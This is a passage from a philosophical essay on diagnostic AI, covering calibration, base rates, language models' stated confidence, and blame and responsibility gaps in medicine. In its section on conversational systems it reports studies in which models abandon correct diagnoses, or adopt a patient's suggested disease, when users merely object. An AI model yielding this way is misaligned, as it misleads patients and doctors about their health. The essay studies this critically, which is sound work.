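Training also has more to do with probability than they allow. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain that developers design most classifiers to output posterior probabilities, meaning the probability of each class given the input. Developers commonly train them to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that for each image equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. Suppose that 85 of every 100 images with a certain appearance are labelled "pneumonia". A network that gives each of them an 85% probability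 of pneumonia has an average penalty of 0.42. Giving 99% would raise the penalty to 0.70, and giving 60% would raise it to 0.57. The penalty is lowest when the probability matches the actual share, so training pushes the network's scores towards frequencies.

However, these are frequencies in the training set, and Babushkina and Votsis have a point here. If the developers collected equal numbers of pneumonia, cancer and tuberculosis images, the scores will reflect a population in which the three diseases are equally common, but few clinics see them equally often.

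A system is calibrated if, for every score p, a proportion p of the patients given that score have the disease. The table gives invented results for the same system at two hospitals.

| Displayed chance of pneumonia | Hospital A: patients with pneumonia per 100 who got this score | Hospital B: patients with pneumonia per 100 who got this score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 8 |
| 55% | 55 | 24 |
| 85% | 85 | 60 |

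At hospital A, about 85% of patients with an AI output of "85% pneumonia" have pneumonia. At hospital B, far fewer do, so a doctor who took the output at face value would be much too confident. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) explains that calibration is normally defined for one distribution of cases, and that a classifier calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to stay calibrated on another.

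Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error. They group cases into bands by score, measure the gap in each band between the average score and the observed share of cases with the condition, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* tested classifiers on 16 conditions visible in chest X-rays, and every model had an error below 0.10. That is encouraging, although a low error is easier to achieve when most conditions are rare, because scores near zero are then usually about right.

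*Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system similar to the one in the X-ray story. The system uses softmax to divide 100% among normal lungs, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. It correctly classified 96.8% of 847 public images and 93.7% of 320 images from a hospital in Kuwait and its affiliated clinics. The paper reports that the probabilities were well calibrated on the public images and acceptably calibrated on the local ones.

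This evidence is weaker than it looks. The local set excluded patients with mixed infections or indeterminate diagnoses, who are among those a doctor would most want help with. The Brier scores for the public images also seem wrong. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The three reported scores total 0.0019, but about 27 mistakes in 847 images would alone bring the total to at least 0.015.

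Good calibration doesn't make a system useful either. If 30% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a system that displays 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients have it. Ferrer and Ramos therefore want developers to compare systems by measures such as cross-entropy, which also reflect how well a system tells patients apart. They argue that a somewhat miscalibrated system can still lead to good decisions. That is true, especially if someone corrects the scores first, but a doctor who sees 85% on a screen usually has no way to correct it.

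### The same result in two populations

The figures for hospital B are lower because a smaller share of its patients have pneumonia. This share is called the prevalence, or base rate. Its effect is easiest to see with a system that displays only "positive" or "negative". Suppose the system has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those who don't.

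| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 20 | 300 |
| Positive result, with the disease | 18 | 270 |
| Positive result, without the disease | 98 | 70 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 16% | 79% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The system is right about 90% of patients in both populations, but a positive result is usually a false alarm in the first and usually correct in the second. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

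chance of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A positive result here multiplies the odds of disease by 90/10, or 9, whatever they were before. I calculated the figures for hospital B in the same way, assuming only that the prevalence of pneumonia is 30% at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. That difference multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 0.26, so a score of 85%, or odds of 17 to 3, falls to odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

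A hospital can correct an AI's scores for a change in prevalence. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) found in 30 medical classification tasks that ignoring such a change can severely damage calibration and decision thresholds. It also found that software could reliably estimate the new prevalence from the data and adjust the classifier without newly labelled cases.

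The correction assumes that diseased patients look the same at both hospitals and that healthy patients do as well. But the scanners and the mix of patients often differ too. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.19 when researchers applied a system unchanged to 614 images from another dataset, and describes this as substantial degradation.

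Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including telling diseased from normal chest X-rays after changes in scanner, population and prevalence. Combining several models improved calibration, but methods that improved it on the new population often worsened it on the original one. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system recalibrated for use elsewhere will be well calibrated for its own patients.

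### What the doctor has to add

The doctor first needs to know whether the AI's output already accounts for the base rate, which is how common the disease is among patients like hers. If the screen shows only "positive", she has to factor in the base rate herself. A percentage calibrated on patients like hers already includes it, so if she lowered that percentage because the disease is rare in her clinic, she would be counting the base rate twice.

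She can also add information the system did not have. Suppose that 85/10/5 is well calibrated for her clinic and that the man has lost a lot of weight. Suppose also, for illustration, that such weight loss is four times as common with cancer as with pneumonia, and twice as common with tuberculosis as with pneumonia. She multiplies 85 by 1, 10 by 4 and 5 by 2, which gives 85, 40 and 10, and then divides each result by their total, 135. Pneumonia falls to 63%, cancer rises to 30% and tuberculosis to 7%. Few doctors would do this on paper, but it shows that one answer from the patient can triple the chance of cancer while pneumonia remains the most likely diagnosis.

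The calculation works only if the weight loss provides evidence independent of what the X-ray already showed about each disease. *BayesPath* (2026), a paper on AI systems for reading pathology slides, warns that treating correlated observations as independent overcounts the evidence. A second AI reading of the same X-ray, for example, adds much less than a blood test would.

Even with an accurate probability, a doctor choosing a treatment must weigh the harms of different mistakes, because they are unequal. Under decision theory, the doctor should choose the action with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a missed cancer causes 100 units of harm, and that a follow-up scan causes 2 and would find the cancer in time. With a 10% chance of cancer, skipping the scan has an expected harm of 10, compared with 2 for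 doing it. The scan is worth doing whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%, even if another diagnosis, such as pneumonia, is far more likely.

So the doctor can reach line 4 of the original reasoning without accepting line 3, by acting on probabilities as Clifford allowed. Babushkina and Votsis are right that the output alone cannot support the treatment. The missing support is mostly information about the patient and the stakes, and she can get much of it without settling whether 85% is a probability or a possibility.

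### Systems that read histories and answer in words

Babushkina and Votsis wrote about image recognition and advised analysing other types of machine learning separately. Some of their argument does not transfer to language models. A model trained on medical writing has processed a great deal of text about what pneumonia is and how often it occurs, so the word "pneumonia" does more in that model than separate two sets of images.

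Their point about partial representation does apply here. A written history contains only what somebody asked about and recorded, and giving a model more of it does not always help. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* describes a case in which adding the patient's age and clinical history led a model to report a rib fracture that the radiology report did not confirm. The study used older models, but a doctor today could still meet the same mistake, in which a model presents something typical of a group of patients as a fact about one of them.

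Base rates are also less clear in a language model than in a classifier, where someone can count the training images. *MoBayes* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a stand-alone "doctor" and found that it did much worse on rare diseases. The paper attributes this to the model giving too much weight to diseases that appear more often in its training text. How often a disease appears in medical writing may have little to do with how common it is in a particular clinic.

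When a language model writes "I am 85% sure", the figure is part of the generated text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this stated confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to words as it writes, and from hedging or refusing to answer. One of these signals can be well calibrated while another is not, and a doctor usually sees only the text.

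The better models' stated confidence is now fairly accurate on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties and asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
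| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more overconfident, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's confidence is reliable. Calibration error varied even more by subject than by model. The average ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

Unlike patients, exam questions come with a list that always includes the right answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with and without the right answer on the list. On 500 ordinary questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. They then replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence was still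 69%.

This looks like the problem of the classifier that has no label for a blood clot. But the test is a little unfair, because the question usually still contained enough information and only the correct answer was missing from the options, so "insufficient information" was not quite true either. In conversation, a model can name a diagnosis that nobody listed or ask for another test. Whether it does so depends only partly on how confident it is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may express low confidence and still answer when it should have asked a question, because its training favours responding.

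There is less evidence from more realistic tasks. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model's probabilities were acceptably calibrated but tended to be too high. It wrongly classified fewer patients as low-risk than the specialists did, mainly because it classified fewer patients as low-risk overall. A doctor who knew this would give more weight to its low-risk predictions than to its high-risk ones.

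The prompt can also change a model's confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models read free-text histories of people with epilepsy to work out where in the brain the seizures began. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the models' average confidence by about 14% for the same patients. Some of that rise may be justified, since better instructions can also improve the answers, but a doctor shouldn't treat a model's confidence as a fact about the patient alone.

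Words such as "probably" need the same testing as percentages. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) grouped diagnostic arguments by whether the model expressed low, medium or high confidence. A baseline model was about equally accurate in all three groups. After training designed to improve the arguments, accuracy rose with expressed confidence, and confident errors fell from 17.4% of all answers to 3.1%. The test used only 50 cases, each run five times, but it suggests that developers can make such words informative.

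Doctors will struggle to find out whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. A hospital that wants to know what "very likely pneumonia" means for its own patients would have to record what the model wrote and check it against the eventual diagnosis.

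## Can a diagnostic mistake belong to the AI?

Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong about some patients. Babushkina (2023), in *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis to an AI diagnostic system?*, argues that we should not say the AI made a mistake in these cases, whether AI systems are tools or something more.

### Errors and mistakes

Babushkina defines an error as a gap between the actual result and the true or expected one, and a mistake as a failure that comes from an agent's own cognitive states, such as missing or wrongly applied knowledge. Her example is a man who believes M stole his wallet when he left it at home. His belief counts as a mistake because he sincerely tried to get it right. If he knew M was innocent, he would be lying, and if he did not care about the truth, he would be bullshitting. When someone points out the facts, he can give up his belief and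 clear M's name.

She sets three constraints on attributing a mistake to an agent:

1. The agent aimed at a correct judgement and failed.
2. The agent could have deviated from the path that guarantees the correct result.
3. The agent was at liberty to deviate from the path laid down in advance.

Babushkina explains the possibility of deviating with the example of a hamster in a wheel, which cannot turn left or right. An agent that could only follow the correct procedure would always be right, so a wrong result would need some other explanation, such as a third party changing the conditions. The requirement of liberty is about control. If a hypnotist had planted the belief about M, we would excuse the man because he could have done nothing about it.

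A tool meets none of these constraints. A blood pressure monitor with a low battery gives a wrong reading, but it was not aiming at the truth and cannot depart from its function. The reading is an error. A human mistake may have caused it, as when a user applies a tool to the wrong kind of case or a programmer skips proper validation. In the X-ray story, the system's output was an error, but whether anyone made a mistake depends on what the developers, the hospital and the doctor did.

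The constraint about deviating fits a pocket calculator better than an image classifier. A classifier follows a fixed path too, but nobody can guarantee that the path leads to the correct diagnosis. The classifier still fails the other two constraints, aim and liberty, so the argument rests mainly on those.

### Agents Π and Ω

Babushkina thinks that anyone who claims AI systems are more than tools must explain what the extra role is, and show that diagnosis could consist of the system's calculations without losing anything important. She tests this with a thought experiment about T, a traveller between possible worlds who is tired, has chest pain and finds it hard to breathe.

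In one world, T consults Π, a human who has altered her brain to work exactly like a deep neural network. She receives an image without knowing that it is an X-ray or that it shows lungs. She measures its colours and compares them with patterns for a few labels, using a filter that a technician made from other images. A third person assigned the labels without sharing the criteria. Π reports that the image is 10% similar to the pattern for condition x, 40% for condition y and 50% for condition w. She never sees T, hears nothing about his symptoms and cannot consult a colleague or try another method.

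If Π's report is wrong, we cannot excuse her by saying that software has no mind, because she is human. Babushkina therefore asks what Π failed to do. Π could not have failed to find a similarity, since there always is one. She could have matched the image to the wrong pattern, but the fault would then lie in the filter or the labels, which she could neither inspect nor change. And she did not fail to answer T's question, "What is wrong with me?", because she never tried to answer it.

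In the other world T sees Ω, who follows the best practice described in medical textbooks. She takes his history, examines him, and forms and tests hypotheses, which she discusses with T and with colleagues. She looks for an explanation of his symptoms that leads to treatment or at least helps him live with the condition. If she overlooks a relevant symptom and reaches the wrong diagnosis, the mistake is hers. If T has a disease unknown to medicine, she fails to diagnose it, but nobody has made a mistake.

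Babushkina concludes that replacing Ω's procedure with Π's would lose the connection to what T feels and to his goals. For example, T may care most about a chronic complaint that none of the labels covers.

The comparison is persuasive for image classifiers, but Π's narrow task does not excuse her by itself. A pathologist may read a slide without meeting the patient or trying to explain all his symptoms, and if she misreads it, the mistake is hers. Unlike Π, she understands what she is looking at, can look again and can phone the surgeon. A person who volunteered for Π's job might be at fault for reporting on images she did not understand, but software does not volunteer. Π is innocent mainly because she lacks knowledge and freedom, and a newer system with a much broader task might still lack the freedom.

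### The blame vacuum

If people blame the system anyway, they create what Babushkina calls a blame vacuum, in which they treat the AI as the offender although it cannot be an appropriate object of blame. Suppose the hospital tells the man with the missed cancer that "the AI got it wrong". Nobody has apologised or promised to change anything, and nobody has mentioned the managers who bought the system without testing it on local patients. Unlike a responsibility gap, a blame vacuum may hide somebody who meets the conditions for responsibility.

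Babushkina's concern is broader than punishment. A responsible professional tries to prevent harm, repairs what she can and acknowledges the wrong, but blaming the software gives everyone a reason to do none of this. Her earlier paper *Robots to Blame?* argued that blaming robots violates the rational constraints on blame and is also morally wrong.

There is evidence that people blame machines. In experiments by Dawtry and Callan (*Hazardous machinery*, 2023), people assigned more agency to machines involved in accidents, and blamed them more as a result, when the machines were described as "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". Kneer and Stuart (*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, 2021) suggest that people blame AI systems because they consider them capable of the guilty mental states that the law looks for in offenders. A company that advertises its product as an autonomous diagnostician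 might therefore attract less blame, if blame for the machine replaces blame for people instead of adding to it.

### Autonomy and sentience

Verdicchio and Perin reach a similar conclusion from a theory of moral agency. As compatibilists, they hold that people can be responsible even though their actions have causes beyond their control. They point out that rules and penalties only make sense because outside influences can change what people decide. In their view, a responsible person deliberates normally, in normal circumstances, and can be motivated by rules.

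A sufficiently advanced robot might meet that description. Verdicchio and Perin therefore add that a moral agent must be aware of its capacity to decide and able to regard an act as its own. They call this self-awareness sentience and think only humans combine it with autonomy. They reason that sanctions are partly meant to show society that someone's conduct was wrong, and that a sanction against an AI system would not do this because nobody would regard the act as the system's own.

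They do allow people to suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system. They compare this with the security measures that courts impose on dangerous offenders who are not responsible because of a mental illness. On this view, a hospital that switches off the X-ray system after the missed cancer is preventing further harm, and people keep the duties connected with the original harm.

In this debate, "sentience" can mean self-awareness or the capacity to feel. Véliz, whose position Verdicchio and Perin adopt, compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that act like us but have no conscious experience. She emphasizes feeling, and holds that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to be morally competent. A language model can now write "that was my mistake" and accurately describe what it got wrong, so anyone arguing from self-awareness has to distinguish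 being self-aware from producing accurate sentences about oneself. The argument from feeling avoids this difficulty, but there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine.

### Systems that take a history

Π describes AMIE poorly. AMIE is a conversational system that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with it by text before urgent care appointments while a physician watched. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses both to generate its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the patient's account, asks for corrections and revises its hypotheses.

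AMIE could not examine anyone, and it offered its diagnoses only as suggestions to discuss with a doctor. But it searched for hypotheses and tested them against the patient's answers, which Babushkina said Π could not do. If a system like this leaves cancer off its list, we can no longer say that it never addressed the patient's question.

It is harder to say whether such a system aims at the truth. One sign that it does would be that it changes its answer when the evidence changes and otherwise keeps it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described his symptoms, received a ranked list of diagnoses and then objected three times without adding clinical information. On average, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations. In 23.2% they adopted the disease the patient had suggested,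 and in the rest they moved to a third diagnosis. A patient who only expressed doubt caused more changes than most of those who proposed a disease.

Some of these changes may have been improvements, since many cases were hard and the first answer could be wrong. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why LLMs Give In* by challenging models only after the models had answered a medical question correctly. Five models switched from the correct answer to the user's false claim in 7.0% of these trials. The rate was 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. The overall rate is lower than Manoranjan and colleagues' figure partly because it counts only lost correct answers and because the questions were mostly factual.

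So when a doctor challenges an AI and it "corrects itself", it may only be agreeing with her. A system that drops a diagnosis because someone repeated an objection is more like the man who does not care who took his wallet than the man who is sincerely mistaken. But the models differ greatly. GPT-OSS-120B gave up a correct answer in only 0.4% of the trials by Ping and colleagues. In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted a disease the researchers had invented, while Gemma-3-27B did so half the time. Developers can reduce a model's tendency to give in to pressure, so this tendency is a weak basis for claiming that no AI system could ever aim at the truth.

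### Choice and chance

A language model meets the liberty constraint in a limited sense at most. It writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a probability distribution, so it could have answered the same question differently. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that randomness does not make a system the author of its output. This seems right, because adding a random step to the X-ray classifier would not make it responsible for its diagnoses.

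Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela studied two language-model agents and concluded that they have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions, and so have "functional" free will. Keshet accepts that a choice can be free even if it has causes, but argues that a model follows statistical correlations instead of responding to reasons.

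When a patient mentions weight loss and a model moves cancer up its list of possible diagnoses, the model is responding to a medical reason in at least one sense. Describing the process as statistical does not show otherwise, just as describing a doctor's neurons would not show that she had no reasons.

Keshet's point about commitment is stronger. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and later write a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. However, a doctor who told one patient that unexplained weight loss calls for a scan, and told the next that it does not, would have to explain the inconsistency and defend one of the two statements or withdraw it.

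*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of its history, an argument that recalls the hypnotised man. But it is hard to explain why training by engineers undermines responsibility when an upbringing and medical school, which also shape a person's values and habits, usually do not.

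### What no longer holds since 2022

The table separates the parts of the argument that depended on image classifiers from the parts that did not.

| What a doctor can do | Image classifier | Conversational system in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the patient's account | No | Yes, in words |
| Form and revise hypotheses | No | Yes, sometimes without new evidence |
| Give reasons when asked | No | Yes, though they may not reflect how it reached the answer |
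| Undertake a professional duty | No | No |
| Make amends for harm | No | No |
| Bear a sanction | No | No |

Making the model better at diagnosis would not change the last three rows. A model can write a moving apology, but a doctor's apology also commits her to action, such as arranging the scan now or changing how she works. The model owns nothing it could give the patient, and its developers decide whether to retrain it. Disconnecting it may protect other patients, but there is no good reason to think the system loses anything it cares about.

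Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, base their case on the "act of profession", a clinician's public commitment to care for the sick with competence and virtue. An AI system cannot make this commitment. They also argue that AI cannot bear epistemic responsibility, because it can predict accurately but cannot justify a particular choice for a particular patient. This argument is less convincing for language models, which can write such a justification, but no one vouches for that justification or must answer for it if it turns out to be careless.

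If owning a mistake requires a professional duty, then whether an AI can own one depends partly on how a community assigns duties. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a position in a normative practice is a standing that people confer, not a capacity that a system can have on its own. Nobody has made an AI system a member of the medical profession, but a community could in principle change whom it holds to its standards, which raises the question of whether it should.

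### The case for holding AI responsible

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) challenges the claim that moral agents must be conscious. She argues that an entity without conscious experience could act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why an act is wrong. She imagines such an entity, a "zombie", that has harmed someone, can explain why it acted and why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no clear reason why its inability to feel the victim's pain should stop us from holding it responsible.

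This challenges Verdicchio and Perin, who need to explain what the missing experience would add. But Semler is describing a possible agent. She says that simple chatbots do not qualify and that a genuine artificial moral agent is still a long way off.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, make a case that does not require AI to be blameworthy at all. They ask what blame is for. They give up on retribution, since blame is unlikely to harm a system without conscious experience, but find that several other purposes survive:

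- Blame can change behaviour, if developers build systems that learn from it.
- It can start a conversation about what went wrong, even among people who cannot converse with the system.
- It can be a protest on behalf of the person harmed.
- It can signal which norms the blamer is committed to.

They point out that we blame slaveholders who died long ago, although the dead cannot reply or reform. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

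In medicine, other reasons probably outweigh it. Blaming the X-ray system may protect the people who chose it, whereas blaming a dead slaveholder rarely lets a living culprit escape. A patient can protest just as loudly against the hospital or the developer, and they can respond. Developers can change a system's behaviour by correcting it with data about its errors. Training it on blame could do harm, because models that already change their answers when a patient insists might learn to do so more readily.

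Altehenger and Menges also cite a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to back AI responsibility with assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that victims receive compensation. This could help the man with the missed cancer, especially if he cannot prove that any person was at fault. But people would have to provide the money, and paying it would settle liability without showing that the mistake was the AI's.

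Even Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, would not treat a genuine artificial moral agent as interchangeable with a human one. She agrees that we have no reason to prefer either of two human doctors who are equal in every medically relevant way. But an AI without consciousness would be different, because it would have no felt emotions and nobody could wrong it. She argues that these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility, so people should keep some decisions for themselves however well the AI reasons about morality. For example, a patient who wants whoever missed his cancer to feel remorse could not get that from such an agent.

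## Does deciding with AI leave nobody responsible?

An AI system cannot own a diagnostic mistake, so when one harms a patient we look for a person who can. Some philosophers think there may be no such person, which would leave a responsibility gap. Their argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what caused it.
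2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias concentrates on the people, while Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) also considers the machine. Sparrow finds that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, nobody could fairly blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon itself, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, which leaves society with the responsibility gap.

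### Does the argument fit a hospital?

Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A false alarm may cause a healthy patient great suffering, but Matthias thinks the programmer made the best available trade-off and is not to blame. In a footnote he considers having a pathologist check each result. He writes that "nobody would need the machine in the first place" if every machine could have an expert to supervise it, and he rejects the idea because this system is for places that have no pathologist.

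Hospitals now routinely pair AI systems with experts, so the argument needs changing to cover hybrid decisions. The doctor in the X-ray story had full control over the prescription, though not over the software's output. If she is not responsible, it must be because she could not have known that the output was wrong.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks. The X-ray classifier stopped learning when its developers finished training it. If it misses 6 cancers in every 100, they can predict that it will miss some, though not in which patients. Matthias partly allows for this. He says the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, even if nobody is responsible when it strands an executive on the 34th floor.

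A harm that is nobody's fault does not always leave a responsibility gap, because a gap exists only if it seems that someone should be responsible. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society accepts the loss. Suppose the hospital tested the X-ray system on local patients, the doctor checked the film and the history, and they still missed the cancer. The patient is due an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame.

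The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's more recent view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If companies escape responsibility they deserve, the problem is weak enforcement, whereas he argued in 2004 that nobody deserves the responsibility.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias identified only one of at least four gaps. The table pairs each gap with a clinical example. The example of the doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis comes from the paper.

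| Gap | What is missing | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone to blame for a wrong, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | A cancer goes untreated, and neither the doctor, the developer nor the hospital could have foreseen the error |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | A doctor cannot tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis |
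| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A public health service cannot say why a private company's triage system puts some patients last |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or their ability or motivation to fulfil it | Managers look only at the time the system saves, and nobody follows up missed diagnoses |

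Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean something close to answerability. They point out that responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies have long had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them is clearly to blame. AI adds more contributors and makes the process harder to understand. They worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat.

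One gap can exist without the others. If a manager knowingly bought an untested system to save money, the manager is to blame for the missed cancer, but the doctor still cannot explain the ranking to her patient. If nobody could have foreseen the error, nobody is to blame, but the doctor must still explain her decision to the patient. Software that explained the ranking might help her do that, but it would not make managers follow up missed diagnoses. The failure to follow up probably matters most in practice, because it occurs while people can still prevent the harm.

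### Answering for the choice to use AI

The handbook chapter *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* groups philosophers by how they respond to responsibility gaps. Some doubt that the gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and the rest disagree about whether anyone can fill them. In medicine, the doubters usually start from the fact that a person chose to use the system.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, attributes this view to the philosophers Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci. A doctor who relies on an opaque system helps cause the outcome, and she should consider the system's opacity before relying on it. Human judgement is often opaque too. A doctor with an unconscious bias cannot say how it affected her diagnosis, but we still hold her responsible for the diagnosis.

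Giubilini takes no side on whether there is a responsibility gap, but he shows that those who doubt it must take "responsible" to mean "answerable". According to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if she is not to blame. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Somebody who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes nothing, in Kiener's view, because she had no obligation to guard against breaking vases. Doctors are in the lorry driver's position because they have an obligation to prevent harm to their patients. There is then no gap in answerability, but it does not follow that anybody is to blame.

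This reply is valid but incomplete. The doctor often did not choose the system, and an argument based on choice applies at least as much to the managers who did.

Giubilini suggests that the clinician might defend herself to a patient or a court by saying that she used a tool more accurate than she is. He reports an objection by Benjamin Lang and colleagues that this defence assumes, without argument, that using the more accurate tool is all her duty requires. Giubilini concludes that anyone who still sees a responsibility gap after the system gave the patient his best chance must believe that doctors owe patients something more, such as a minimum chance of a correct diagnosis. Providing that might take more time and money for each diagnosis, which the health system would have to supply.

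We don't need a new standard to see that the doctor in the X-ray case should also have asked whether the man had lost weight, however accurate the software was.

### Ultimate responsibility for the physician

Official guidance often answers more simply that the physician bears ultimate responsibility. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, find this idea in statements by several influential bodies, including the European Commission's expert group on AI and the German Ethics Council. They take it to mean that the doctor, as the end user, is responsible for countering the system's errors. This is a heavier burden than making the final decision, because a person can make that decision without deserving praise or blame for everything that influenced it.

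They object that the doctor often lacks the knowledge to take this responsibility. Suppose an AI system is right about 95% of cases and she is right about 85%. She cannot tell from these figures who is right about a particular patient, because she and the system make different mistakes. She usually knows whether she is tired and whether the case is a textbook one. But she has little idea whether the case is hard for the system, which may fail at things that people find easy. One image classifier gave a 99% probability that a dragonfly was a manhole cover. A new hospital scanner can alter images in ways that no person would notice but that mislead the software.

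Herrmann and colleagues doubt that explanations would solve the problem. Suppose a heat map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour. This could be an error, like that of a system that treated a physician's pen marks on the skin as a sign of melanoma, or it could be a real sign of disease that nobody has noticed before. Finding out which would take a research project, which is not possible while a patient is waiting. In other settings there is no time to consider an explanation at all. For example, one AI system recommends where to place stitches during heart valve repair, when the surgeon has only minutes. Herrmann and colleagues propose limiting the physician's responsibility, working out different rules for different uses of AI, and considering placing more of the responsibility on manufacturers and health institutions.

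Herrmann and colleagues are right that having the last word does not give a doctor the knowledge to use it well. But they also say that she cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with an opaque system, which goes too far for most diagnoses. They concede in a footnote that their argument about heat maps assumes she cannot invalidate the output by gathering more evidence. She often can, for example by ordering a CT scan. They also accept that information the system never had, such as what she felt when she examined the patient, can outweigh the system's track record.

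This suggests dividing responsibility by the kind of error. The doctor should answer for failing to catch errors that the history, an examination or an ordinary test would have exposed. The people who can test the system on thousands of images should answer for errors that nobody could detect at the bedside, since blaming the doctor for those would mean blaming her for other people's decisions. The boundary moves as the technology changes. A language model that lists its reasons gives the doctor more to check than a percentage does, so she can fairly be expected to catch more of its errors if the hospital gives her time.

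### Taking on responsibility in advance

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and black box healthcare AI*, accept that opaque systems create responsibility gaps and that these gaps are a serious moral problem. As a solution, they propose that the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some responsibility, including for harms for which they are not strictly blameworthy. They argue that using opaque AI in healthcare is then permissible. They call this process responsibilisation, a word the philosopher John Danaher uses for facing a tragic choice openly and accepting responsibility for how one resolves it instead of passing it to somebody else. Lang and colleagues want the parties to do this together.

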